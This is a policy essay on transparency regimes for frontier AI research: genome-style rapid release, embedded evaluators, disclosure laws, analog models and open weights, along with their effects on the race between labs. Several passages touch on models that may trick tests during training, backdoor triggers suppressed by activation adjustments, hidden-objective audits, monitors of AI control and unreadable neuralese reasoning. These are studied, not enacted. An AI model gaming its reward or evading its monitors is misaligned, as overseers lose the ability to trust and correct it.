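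OpenAI was more open here than a typical author is. It disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so readers can tell that most attempts produced nothing the company considered worth publishing. It also estimated the computing power used. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. An independent group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI neither named the model nor published the prompts.

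The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of those families, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes the summaries as abridged. The collection contains a lot of mathematics but almost no information about how to train a model that can do it.

Under total research transparency, the training code would have been open from the start, and the public could have asked for the prompts and chains of thought from all 4,000 attempts if OpenAI tested the model on a research campus. Mathematicians would have known what the model was doing in September, when OpenAI announced that it had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but did not list them.

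The first day also showed what it is like to receive so much research at once. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. OpenAI had selected these results and written them up, which nobody would do for most of the logs on a research campus. Training methods would also be harder to check than proofs, which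 a computer can verify, because no program can certify that a method will still work on a model ten times larger.

### Norms that ask for delay

Some researchers think certain findings should come out slowly. Computer security specialists who discover a software flaw usually tell the maker first and give it time, often 90 days, to fix the problem before they tell anyone else. In AI, the best-known example is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a text-writing model. In February 2019 the company published only a small version, and over the next nine months it released larger ones while watching for misuse. Some people also want labs to review risky papers before publication, so they can remove dangerous details or hold the paper back.

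Total research transparency conflicts with only part of this. GPT-2's staged release concerned weights, which the regime would never publish. Companies could still test a model for months before letting customers use it. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Under the proposal, it could have taken the same six months, but outsiders could have followed the work.

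The main conflict is over when knowledge becomes public. Suppose a safety researcher on a campus discovers a short text that makes every current chatbot ignore its safety training. A security specialist would warn the companies and wait before publishing. Under the proposed rule, anyone can request the record of her experiment that same afternoon. She can still warn the companies, but she can't give them 90 days to fix the problem before others can learn about it.

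Plan A would deal with most dangerous discoveries by limiting the research that leads to them, in effect replacing review before publication with review before research. That could work for research whose risks people can foresee. It would not help with an accidental discovery unless the exception for sensitive information covers it and somebody applies the exception before the first request arrives.

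### The Bermuda Principles

Geneticists have tried publishing research almost as it happens. The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. In February 1996, about fifty of its scientists and funders met in Bermuda. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were sequencing the DNA of a small worm, proposed that laboratories put new human sequence online every day, without waiting to write a paper. American funders had previously allowed six months, according to NHGRI (2003), the US government's genome research institute. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the idea to the worm biologists' habit of sharing unfinished maps to catch errors and avoid duplicating work.

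The resulting text was less strict than its common name, the 24-hour rule, suggests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* summarizes it as saying that laboratories should release sequence "as soon as possible", with some making automatic daily releases of every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* describes the aim as release without any privileged "first sight or use". Total research transparency would fall slightly short of that standard, because engineers on the campus would have a head start.

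Some of the objections would also apply to AI experiments. Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist who boycotted the meeting, said that a laboratory needed more than a day to find out whether its machine was running properly. One delegate said that colleagues disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis", since everyone would see when their work had gone wrong. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran an independent sequencing institute, didn't mind if some centres released data nightly but objected to imposing this on every laboratory. Sulston replied that the daily data were only a preliminary release, which people could use or ignore. His laboratory labelled them as incomplete and possibly wrong. AI labs could label a half-finished loss curve in the same way.

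The principles had little legal force, so the funders enforced them. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, and in 1996 both made rapid release a condition of their grants. The project also penalized laboratories that withheld data. A laboratory could reserve a region of the genome, but from 1997 it could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before.

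Other countries gave in under pressure. Germany had planned to let scientists keep data confidential for up to six months and then to give a group of drug companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 two senior American officials wrote that a country with such a policy was not really taking part in the Human Genome Project. Germany dropped the policy for its main sequencing laboratories within a year. Japan never formally adopted the principles, but its funder tacitly let the leading scientist follow them. Even willing participants often fell behind. In 1997 technical problems limited some centres to releasing data every three months, and Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that few laboratories ever managed daily release.

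This precedent shows that competing laboratories in several countries can publish unfinished work quickly if their funders require it. But the principles applied only to laboratories "funded for the public good". Venter's company Celera, which sequenced the human genome with private money, did not have to follow them, and frontier AI labs mostly spend private money too. Under Plan A, governments would need other leverage, most obviously their control over who may use the research data centers.

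The laboratories also gave up less than an AI company would. The human genome is the same whoever sequences it first, and a laboratory that released its sequence still had its machines, staff and grant. Much of the money came from later steps, such as finding out what a gene does and developing a drug. American law gave scientists a year after publication to apply for a patent, although most other countries did not. The drug company Merck paid Waterston's laboratory to publish gene fragments within 48 hours, because it feared that other companies would patent them and block its own research. An AI training method, by contrast, may be what puts one company ahead of another. Some AI companies might still favor publication as Merck did, for example if they make their money from chips or from data that only they have.

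The genome project's output was also easier to standardize than AI research. From 1997, a finished sequence was allowed at most one error in 10,000 letters, and two laboratories could check each other's work by reassembling the same raw data. Nobody has a comparable standard for a training idea that has failed twice but might work on a larger model.

Finally, few people in 1996 thought that reading anonymous human DNA could hurt anyone. Geneticists later had to modify daily, unrestricted release, partly because they had begun to use data from identifiable people, who have a right to privacy (Cook-Deegan et al., 2017). Publishing a training method carries a different danger, because anyone with enough chips can use it to build a more capable model.

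## Weaker and different forms of openness

A government could limit who sees the research, to keep covert projects from getting the methods. It could also make labs publish their safety plans but keep their methods private, or have them release models without explaining how they trained them. Some of these alternatives have only been proposed, while others are already in laws or contracts.

### Research inside a security boundary

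The AI Futures Project describes two arrangements that would keep research on guarded campuses. Both would let the United States and China check on each other and would let ordinary users keep using finished models.

Under filtered transparency, the researchers and their machines are inside a physical security boundary, along with American and Chinese auditors who have enough access to verify the deal and judge whether the work is safe. Any information may enter. Weights may leave for the inference data centers, researchers may go home, and the auditors may send out reports on what the models can do and which features of their design matter for safety. Both sides must approve the reports, and the public may get only a redacted version.

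The redactions determine how much the public learns. A lightly redacted report might explain the training method that halves costs, while a heavily redacted one might disclose only that training became cheaper that quarter. In either case, a university scientist who doubted a company's safety case couldn't run an experiment on the campus to test it, so the relatively small group inside the boundary would have to find the mistakes.

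Secrets would still get out, because researchers remember what they worked on. By one guess, nearly half of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with about two thirds under total research transparency. If that's right, a government would give up a lot of public scrutiny for a fairly modest gain in secrecy.

Algorithmic security is meant to stop these leaks too. Researchers and auditors would live on the site and could not leave or send messages out. Auditors would also stop issuing reports, partly because somebody could hide pieces of the weights in them. Only finished weights would leave, so people outside would have to trust the auditors without checking their work. Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb, censored its scientists' mail and restricted their travel, but Klaus Fuchs still passed the design to the Soviet Union.

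The proposal doesn't specify how long people would have to stay. If they could leave after a year, they would take with them everything they had learned, including discoveries from the month before they left. The rule would then delay leaks by a few months on average, so lasting secrecy would require much longer stays.

The authors think the choice depends mainly on whether covert projects or bad regulation is the greater danger. They worry more about bad regulation, so they prefer to give the public access. Someone more worried about covert projects has a reason to prefer the boundary, but would have to believe it can hold against a determined state, a level of security the authors call "incredibly difficult".

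### A ban on the research itself

Governments could also forbid the research that leads to discoveries. The AI Futures Project lists a ban on AI research that needs a lot of computing power as a fourth option, and in its scenario the world adopts such a ban for about six months in 2029. Countries would declare their computing power and admit inspectors, but nobody would need to read anyone else's code.

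The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

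A limit on computing power wouldn't work for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without being monitored. The agreement would therefore also ban research into better training algorithms for general AI, though it would allow specialised work such as self-driving cars.

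This part of the ban would be harder to verify, because people can do research without many chips. The draft relies on the small number of people with the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

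Inspectors would learn where the chips are and what they are being used for. The public would see little new research, because little would be done. Plan A would permit a few discoveries and publish them, while MIRI's draft aims for none. The draft concedes that this would give up useful AI capabilities, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers.

### What disclosure laws require

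Existing laws require much less than total transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments.

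Some information goes only to the state. The company must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also sends the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

A company may redact its public documents to remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But the law doesn't require companies to disclose training code or experiments, so most research stays private without redaction.

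New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same requirements but a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) names Illinois's SB 315 as a third law with the same core requirements. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that state laws make companies publish safety frameworks but don't guarantee that the frameworks are adequate.

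The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply in August 2025, cover more of the research, but only officials see most of it. A developer must document how it designed and trained a model, including the reasons for its main design choices, and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code.

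The European public gets a summary of the training data, including a list of the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. Total research transparency would do almost the reverse, since it would keep much of the data closed.

The labs' own proposals for legislation also leave their methods private. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) asked for public safety frameworks and summaries of model tests, and would let labs redact both. It also proposed making it illegal for a lab to lie about following its framework, so that existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who exposed the lie. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws by adding annual audits and a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluators could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and companies could redact trade secrets and other proprietary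 information from what they publish.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An outside evaluator can see a lab's secrets without publishing them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model aren't enough. A model may do harm while the company is using it internally, before any outsider has tested it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone can't show.

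Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the labs they assess.

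METR has no such joint business with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it won't publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, including details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It would rather have evaluators read this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

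OpenAI's arrangements began with a dispute over its dismissal of three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story carried by Formosa Deportiva.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

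Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. They can examine relevant code, training data and partly trained models, but only for agreed questions, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property and chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

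If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish the claim unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its report, but it can't request changes merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers could therefore learn that Apollo found a problem without seeing the evidence for it.

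Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. The limits on scope support his argument, because an employee who hears about a problem in another project can usually ask about it, whereas Apollo's staff may have no right to. Even if evaluators had full access, the company would still make the decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight when deciding what to build.

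### Confidential reports on automated research

Governments could also ask companies for regular figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI systems. ARI wants these figures because such automation could speed up development until safety standards can't keep pace. Its plan would cover companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

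These companies would file a confidential report every quarter, much as listed companies report their finances. They would disclose, for instance, the share of computing power that goes to research AI systems do on their own and the share of those systems' output that a human checks. If automation changed significantly between reports, the company would have four business days to tell the government.

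The public would get an annual report with combined figures and, for safety and oversight work only, summaries of the companies' filings. Freedom-of-information exemptions would protect trade secrets. OpenAI also suggests giving the government measurements of progress in automated research and having outside assessors check them. Officials could learn from either scheme that development was speeding up, but outside scientists would still lack the details they need to check a safety case.

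### Sharing a model with rivals

Another proposal, internal model transparency, would require a company to let researchers at other labs use a new model once its own staff began using it. The outside researchers could send requests to the model but wouldn't get its weights, code or training methods.

The aim is to make automated research less attractive as a way to beat competitors. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that is excellent at programming and uses it to develop a better science model. If Google DeepMind's researchers can use the same programming model, they can combine it with their own scientific data and perhaps build the better science model first. Anthropic would then gain less by automating its research. Labs can currently refuse such access, as Anthropic did in August 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude.

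The rule would be easier to monitor than total research transparency, because inspectors would mainly have to check that rivals were getting the real model. A lab might still offer rivals a weaker version or charge an absurd price. The proposal's author admits that sharing would probably speed up AI progress in the short term, because weaker labs would catch up. Labs would still want excellent programming models, since customers pay a lot for them.

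### Small public models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest that labs publish a small "analog" of each frontier model instead. Within one to three months of releasing a model, a lab would publish the weights of an analog with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters. The analog would have a similar architecture and be trained on the same data and on the large model's outputs. The lab would also publish training scripts or equivalent documentation and a general description of the data, but could keep the full model, the detailed data and its proprietary training techniques private.

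Researchers could use the small model to look for ways to make the large one safer. One experiment cited in support used models with a planted back door, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Researchers found an adjustment to a small model's activations that suppressed the behaviour, then translated it for models three and six times as large. The trigger had worked almost every time in the larger models, but after the adjustment it worked less than 5 percent of the time.

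This is encouraging, but an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the frontier model. Another experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite also transferred adjustments between fairly small models, from 1 or 3 billion parameters to 8 billion. They acknowledge that a frontier model may behave in ways that never appear in its analog. For example, a small model may be too weak to plan a deception, so safety tests on it would find no deception.

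Their cost estimate also looks low. They put an 8-billion-parameter analog at about $93,000, including 5,700 chip-hours for initial training. Meta reported using about 1.3 million chip-hours to train a Llama 3 model of that size, which would cost about $16 million at their hourly price. A lab could spend less by training the analog on part of the data, but the proposal asks for identical data. A frontier lab could still afford $16 million.

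### Open weights

Releasing open weights gives the public the full-size model. Developers choose whether and when to publish the weights, and often do so on the day they launch the model. Researchers can then study the model's activations, and users can keep running it if the developer closes down or stops selling it.

A model's weight files and the software that runs them reveal its architecture, but not how the developer prepared the data, which experiments failed or what the training code rewarded. Some developers publish these things too. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models along with the weights. Most open-weight companies don't release all of this.

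A developer can't recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. The AI Futures Project would rather publish research than weights, because training a finished model to stop refusing requests takes far less computing power than building a comparable model from published code. One reader suggested that companies disclose some of their research and also release some weights so that universities and independent researchers can work on safety.

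### Are code and data easier to audit than weights?

Plan A also argues that total research transparency would be better than open weights for checking whether an AI can be trusted. People can inspect open-source software for hidden functions, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in this way. Plan A therefore claims that training code and data are far easier to audit, and that a user who suspects an AI of having a secret agenda would learn more from them than from the weights.

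Some kinds of tampering seem easier to detect with the training data than with the weights alone. If a developer trained a model to praise a politician whenever a certain phrase appears, the training data might contain hundreds of examples with that phrase. Someone with only the weights might have to guess the phrase before noticing anything wrong.

But a reader replied that the weights would be more useful today than the code and data. Researchers have a reasonable number of techniques that need only the weights, such as looking for patterns in a model's activations when it lies. They have far fewer that need only the training code and data, unless they can afford to train a model themselves. The reader called this a guess and thought nobody should be very confident either way.

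Another reader argued that weights matter more as labs rely more on reinforcement learning. Suppose a company rewards a programming model when its code passes a set of tests. An auditor can't tell from the tasks and the reward rule whether the model learned to write good code or to trick the tests. Transcripts of the model's attempts may reveal some cheating, but they won't necessarily show how it will behave on tasks unlike those in training.

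One experiment suggests that auditors do better with more access, but it doesn't show which kind of access matters most. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

A co-author admitted in the discussion that their comparison was somewhat misleading, because total research transparency would hide most of the training data as well as the weights. An auditor could read the code and the transcripts, but would depend on software inside the campus to examine the rest.

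The proposal lets outsiders run experiments on half-trained models but doesn't specify how much access they would have. If they could run their own inspection tools on a model's activations and receive the results, they could do much of what open weights allow. If they could only question the model and see its answers, they couldn't use many of the techniques the first reader had in mind.

### The alternatives compared

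| Arrangement | What people can see or use | Who gets access | When | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Code, experiments, training runs and transcripts | Everyone | During the research, on request | Weights, activations, much of the data |
| Filtered transparency | The research; redacted reports for the public | Auditors inside; the public through reports | During the research for auditors; later for the public | Whatever the redactions remove |
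| Algorithmic security | The research | Researchers and auditors confined to the site | During the research | All research, from everyone outside |
| Research ban (MIRI's draft) | Location and use of chips; permitted training runs | Inspectors | Continuously | Little new research exists to hide |
| State disclosure laws | Safety frameworks, risk summaries; incident reports | The public; the state for incidents | At release; within days of an incident | Code, methods, experiments, trade secrets |
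| EU rules | Summary of training data; technical documentation | The public for the summary; officials for the rest | At release; on request | Code and detailed methods, from the public |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, code, data and staff, within agreed limits | Chosen evaluators; the public through their reports | During development; reports later | Material outside the agreed scope; redacted evidence |
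| Reports on automated research (ARI's plan) | Figures on AI-run research and human checks | Government; the public through summaries | Quarterly, and within four business days of a major change | Methods; most company figures, from the public |
| Internal model sharing | Use of a lab's internal models | Researchers at rival labs | Once the lab's own staff use them | Weights, code, data, methods |
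| Analog models | Weights of a small model, with training scripts | Everyone | One to three months after the large model's release | The large model, detailed data, proprietary techniques |
| Open weights | Weights and architecture of the full model | Everyone | When the developer chooses | Usually data, training code and experiments |

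## Whether publishing discoveries removes the reason to race for them

Most of these alternatives would let labs keep their training methods secret. Plan A treats this as a weakness, on the grounds that secrecy is what makes a discovery worth racing for. It argues that if every competitor got a new method on the day its inventors first tested it, no company would gain much by finding it first, and companies would stop trying so hard.

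### The argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Labs look for algorithmic discoveries because a discovery puts them ahead of their competitors.
2. A lab that has to publish a discovery immediately doesn't stay ahead.
3. A lab that can't stay ahead spends less on looking for discoveries.
4. When labs spend less on discoveries, AI improves more slowly and the race eases.

Neuralese, or model reasoning that humans can't read, is one example. Many AI researchers agree that readable chains of thought help with safety and would be a shame to lose. Each company still has a reason to study neuralese, because it might produce better models and another company may go ahead if one holds back. Under total research transparency, a company could see whether anyone was making a serious attempt, and if nobody was, it could leave neuralese alone. Going ahead anyway would make its own models harder to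 monitor in exchange for an advantage that its competitors would immediately share.

Under filtered transparency, government auditors would see the research but competitors wouldn't. The authors expect that companies would then go back to studying neuralese, each hoping to gain an advantage. A company that had already started might also try to persuade the government that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounded.

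In this example, auditors could reassure companies without any research being published by telling them that nobody was working on neuralese. METR did something similar when it asked four companies about neuralese and reported that all of them said no. Publication is necessary only to remove the exclusive advantage a company would gain from a discovery.

A discovery might also stay profitable after it is published. If neuralese made models much cheaper to run, a company could profit from it even if all its competitors used it too. Companies might then all adopt it without racing, and only a ban would stop them.

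### What a discovery is worth

Suppose a research project costs $300 million, and the method it produces earns the company an extra $100 million a month as long as nobody else has it.

| Exclusive lead | Extra earnings | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | $600 million | $300 million profit |
| Three months | $300 million | Breaks even |
| One month | $100 million | $200 million loss |

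A company will fund a $300 million project if it expects a six-month lead, but not if it expects competitors to catch up within a month. Long leads matter more because research often fails. If only half of such projects succeed, each success costs $600 million, and even six months of exclusive use only covers that cost.

A publication rule would mostly discourage expensive research. If an engineer's idea costs $5 million to test and earns the same $100 million a month, it pays for itself in less than two days, so labs would still test cheap ideas like this one. If AI agents make research cheaper, the rule would discourage less of it.

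A company that spends $4 billion a year on computing power would save $400 million a year if the method cut that bill by a tenth. Its competitors have the method too, so it may have to pass half of the saving on to customers through lower prices. It would then keep $200 million, which, with the $100 million from its month alone with the method, would cover the cost of the project in the first year. It would make a profit in the second year. A start-up that spends $200 million a year on computing power would keep only $10 million a year of its savings, so it wouldn't run the project.

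In this example, research on new methods continues after publication, but only at the companies with the most chips. There is some evidence that a big computing budget makes a shared method more valuable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested well-known improvements on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, although an earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In further experiments, they found that the transformer's advantage over an older architecture grew with computing power. A company with a hundred thousand chips therefore gets more out of the published transformer design than a university does.

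Large companies would still prefer a competitor to pay for the research. If four of them would each keep $200 million a year from the same method, each has a reason to wait for another to start. They might delay the project for years, or split the cost at $75 million each and all make money. In the second case, they would make the discovery without a race.

Plan A's ceiling on capabilities would reduce what a lab gains from a method that makes models smarter, if the governments didn't let it build smarter models. The lab would gain as much as before from a method that makes permitted models cheaper to run. Such a method could also make it cheaper to train a more capable model once the governments raised the ceiling.

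### How much of a lead is secret

The plan describes algorithmic advantages as the labs' main protection against competitors. The METR staff member writing in Planned Obsolescence likewise expects the rule to wipe out most of the value of the labs' intellectual property, but also names computing power as another big part of America's lead over China.

If computing power matters much more than private methods, companies lose less by publishing those methods, but publishing also gives them less reason to stop racing. *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used training and test data on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 to estimate how much of a model's performance depended on its computing power, its release date and its developer. Among the most capable models, computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences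 in performance. Private techniques mattered more for smaller models, where some companies needed much less computing power than others to reach the same level. Two models from the same developer also sometimes differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 40.

On these figures, publication would remove only a modest part of the leading labs' advantage over each other. But the study may understate the value of secrets, because it can count a technique known to several top labs but not to outsiders as general progress instead of a private technique. Companies also disclose much less about their computing power than they once did, so some of the underlying figures are estimates. Even a small difference in performance can win a lot of customers.

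A different problem is that the top labs overtook each other every month or two from early 2025 to July 2026, without any duty to publish. That July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 roughly matched Anthropic's Fable model, which had been ahead for only a couple of weeks. If a lead of a month or two were worth as little as in the example above, the labs should already have cut back their research.

Labs may do research to avoid falling behind as well as to get ahead. A lab that stopped improving its models today would lose customers within months. If it could copy its competitors' methods from a public database, cutting back would be safer. Publication would therefore reduce the fear of losing as well as the reward for winning, which supports the argument that it would weaken the reason to race. But the lab would still have to match its competitors' chips and data, and competition over those could be just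 as intense.

### How long the first company would stay ahead

Before a published method reaches a competitor's products, the competitor has to notice it, test it and use it to train a model. If the competitor's next large training run starts in three months, a company that uses the method today has a lead of at least three months, which is enough to break even in the example.

The inventors of a new method need time to test it, and under total research transparency their competitors could watch the tests. Suppose the inventors spend four months checking that the method works on larger and larger models. A competitor who has followed those tests could begin its own training run in the same week as the inventors. The inventors' lead would be much longer under a rule that required publication only when the model went on sale, because the competitor would not have seen the tests.

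Being first can also bring in profit after the lead has ended. A business that adopts a programming assistant trains its staff on it and connects it to its software, so it may not switch when another company offers an equally good one a month later. Suppose the one-month lead in the example also wins customers who bring in $10 million a month in profit for the next two years. That adds $240 million to the first month's $100 million, and the project now makes a profit of $40 million.

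Those customers' requests also show the company where its model fails, and the proposal would keep this information private. A competitor could copy the published training method but not the record of millions of users' requests. So a company might keep part of its lead even if it complied fully with the rule.

### Prestige

Scientists compete to be first even when they earn nothing from exclusive use of a discovery. A public database would show who had submitted an idea first, which might make AI researchers more eager to compete for credit. They could also use that record to get better jobs. Companies would rarely spend $300 million for prestige, but prestige might be enough to motivate many cheaper discoveries.

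Philosophers of science have modelled why academics share their work. In one model, several groups pursue a discovery and the first to reach it gets all the credit. If sharing helps every group equally, everyone reaches the discovery sooner and each group's chance of being first stays the same, so they do better by sharing everything than by sharing nothing. If sharing helps some groups more than others, a group that expects its chances to fall has a reason to withhold its work, and the others then stop sharing too.

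In another model, researchers work through a project in stages and get credit for each stage they are first to publish. The early stages bring more credit than later ones relative to the effort they take, so the researchers publish as they go. AI companies, by contrast, make most of their money at the end, when they have a working product to sell. A company that published its early stages would help its competitors reach the profitable one.

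These models suggest why governments would probably have to compel companies to publish. They give little reason to think publishing would slow research, since all the groups finish sooner in the model where sharing helps everyone equally. Left alone, labs might keep capability research secret but share safety research, because it probably has little effect on who wins. The public would then learn less about how AI models work than if labs published everything, but capabilities might also advance more slowly.

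### Research that only its owner can use

Companies could get around the second step of the argument by choosing research that is useless without their private data or special hardware, as suggested earlier. For example, a company might be choosing between a training method that works on any text and one that works only on its records of how customers use its programming assistant. It would have to publish the code in both cases. Competitors could use the first method immediately but would have to collect similar records before using the second. The company therefore has a reason to choose the second method, even if the first would have improved AI more.

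This is probably a smaller problem for Plan A than for someone who wants knowledge to spread. Plan A aims to reduce the number of discoveries that covert projects can use, and a method that needs private data or special hardware is hard to pass on.

Companies would still race to get exclusive data, sign up customers and design specialized chips. Other companies would also find it harder to catch up, even though publication is partly meant to help them do so. The more research depended on closed data, the less outsiders could learn from the published code.

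### Less effort, better results

Publication could speed up progress even if it reduces the amount of research, because each researcher can build on everyone else's work. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015), by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani, reports a field experiment that measured both effects.

Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment was a programming contest with cash prizes, based on a problem in computational biology. They divided the 733 participants into matched groups. In some groups, participants could see and reuse each other's intermediate solutions during the contest. In others, everyone's work stayed secret until the end.

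When participants could see each other's solutions, fewer people took part and they put in less effort, consistent with the incentive argument. But their average performance was higher, because they concentrated on the approaches that were already working best. The groups that worked in secret tried a wider range of approaches, and their results varied more.

This is the closest experimental evidence available, because the open groups disclosed unfinished work as well as final results. It supports the claim that disclosure reduces effort but weakens the claim that less effort means slower progress. The contest was still very different from work at a frontier lab. It lasted days or weeks, participants did not need enormous computing budgets, and the organisers supplied the problem. Disclosure might reduce a company's research much more when each attempt costs hundreds of millions of dollars.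 The narrower range of approaches might also have larger effects over years than in one contest, since a method that looks unpromising at first sometimes turns out to be the best.

Evidence from genetics also suggests that open access speeds up later research. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the genes that Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project, whose laboratories followed the Bermuda Principles on rapid release. Celera used contracts to restrict how others used its data and charged commercial users. The restrictions on a gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of these genes.

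Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that had been public from the start, and followed individual genes before and after they became public. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later scientific research and the development of products, such as genetic tests, by about 20 to 30 percent. The gap outlasted the restrictions, which applied for two years at most.

If AI methods behave like genes in this respect, publishing them would lead to more discoveries. But Williams didn't measure whether Celera would have sequenced the genes without the restrictions, so her result covers only the benefit of sharing something that already exists. Later work suggests that the form of the restriction matters. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that, on average, patents on human genes had no important effect on later research.

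A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post made a similar objection about AI itself. He argued that most advances came from researchers sharing what they knew, and that OpenAI and Anthropic owed their success to Google's decision to publish the transformer. He proposed slowing AI down by keeping discoveries inside the lab that made them, allowing only researchers with security clearances to work with advanced methods, and making it a serious crime to spread those methods. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, but said he was open to them if they had enough political support and someone found a way to reduce the harms.

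The disagreement partly depends on how often labs discover the same things independently. Suppose five labs each make ten discoveries a year and keep them secret, and no two labs find the same thing. Each lab can use only its own ten. If a publication rule cuts research in half, each lab makes five discoveries but can use all 25. Research would have to fall by more than 80 percent before each lab had fewer than ten discoveries to use.

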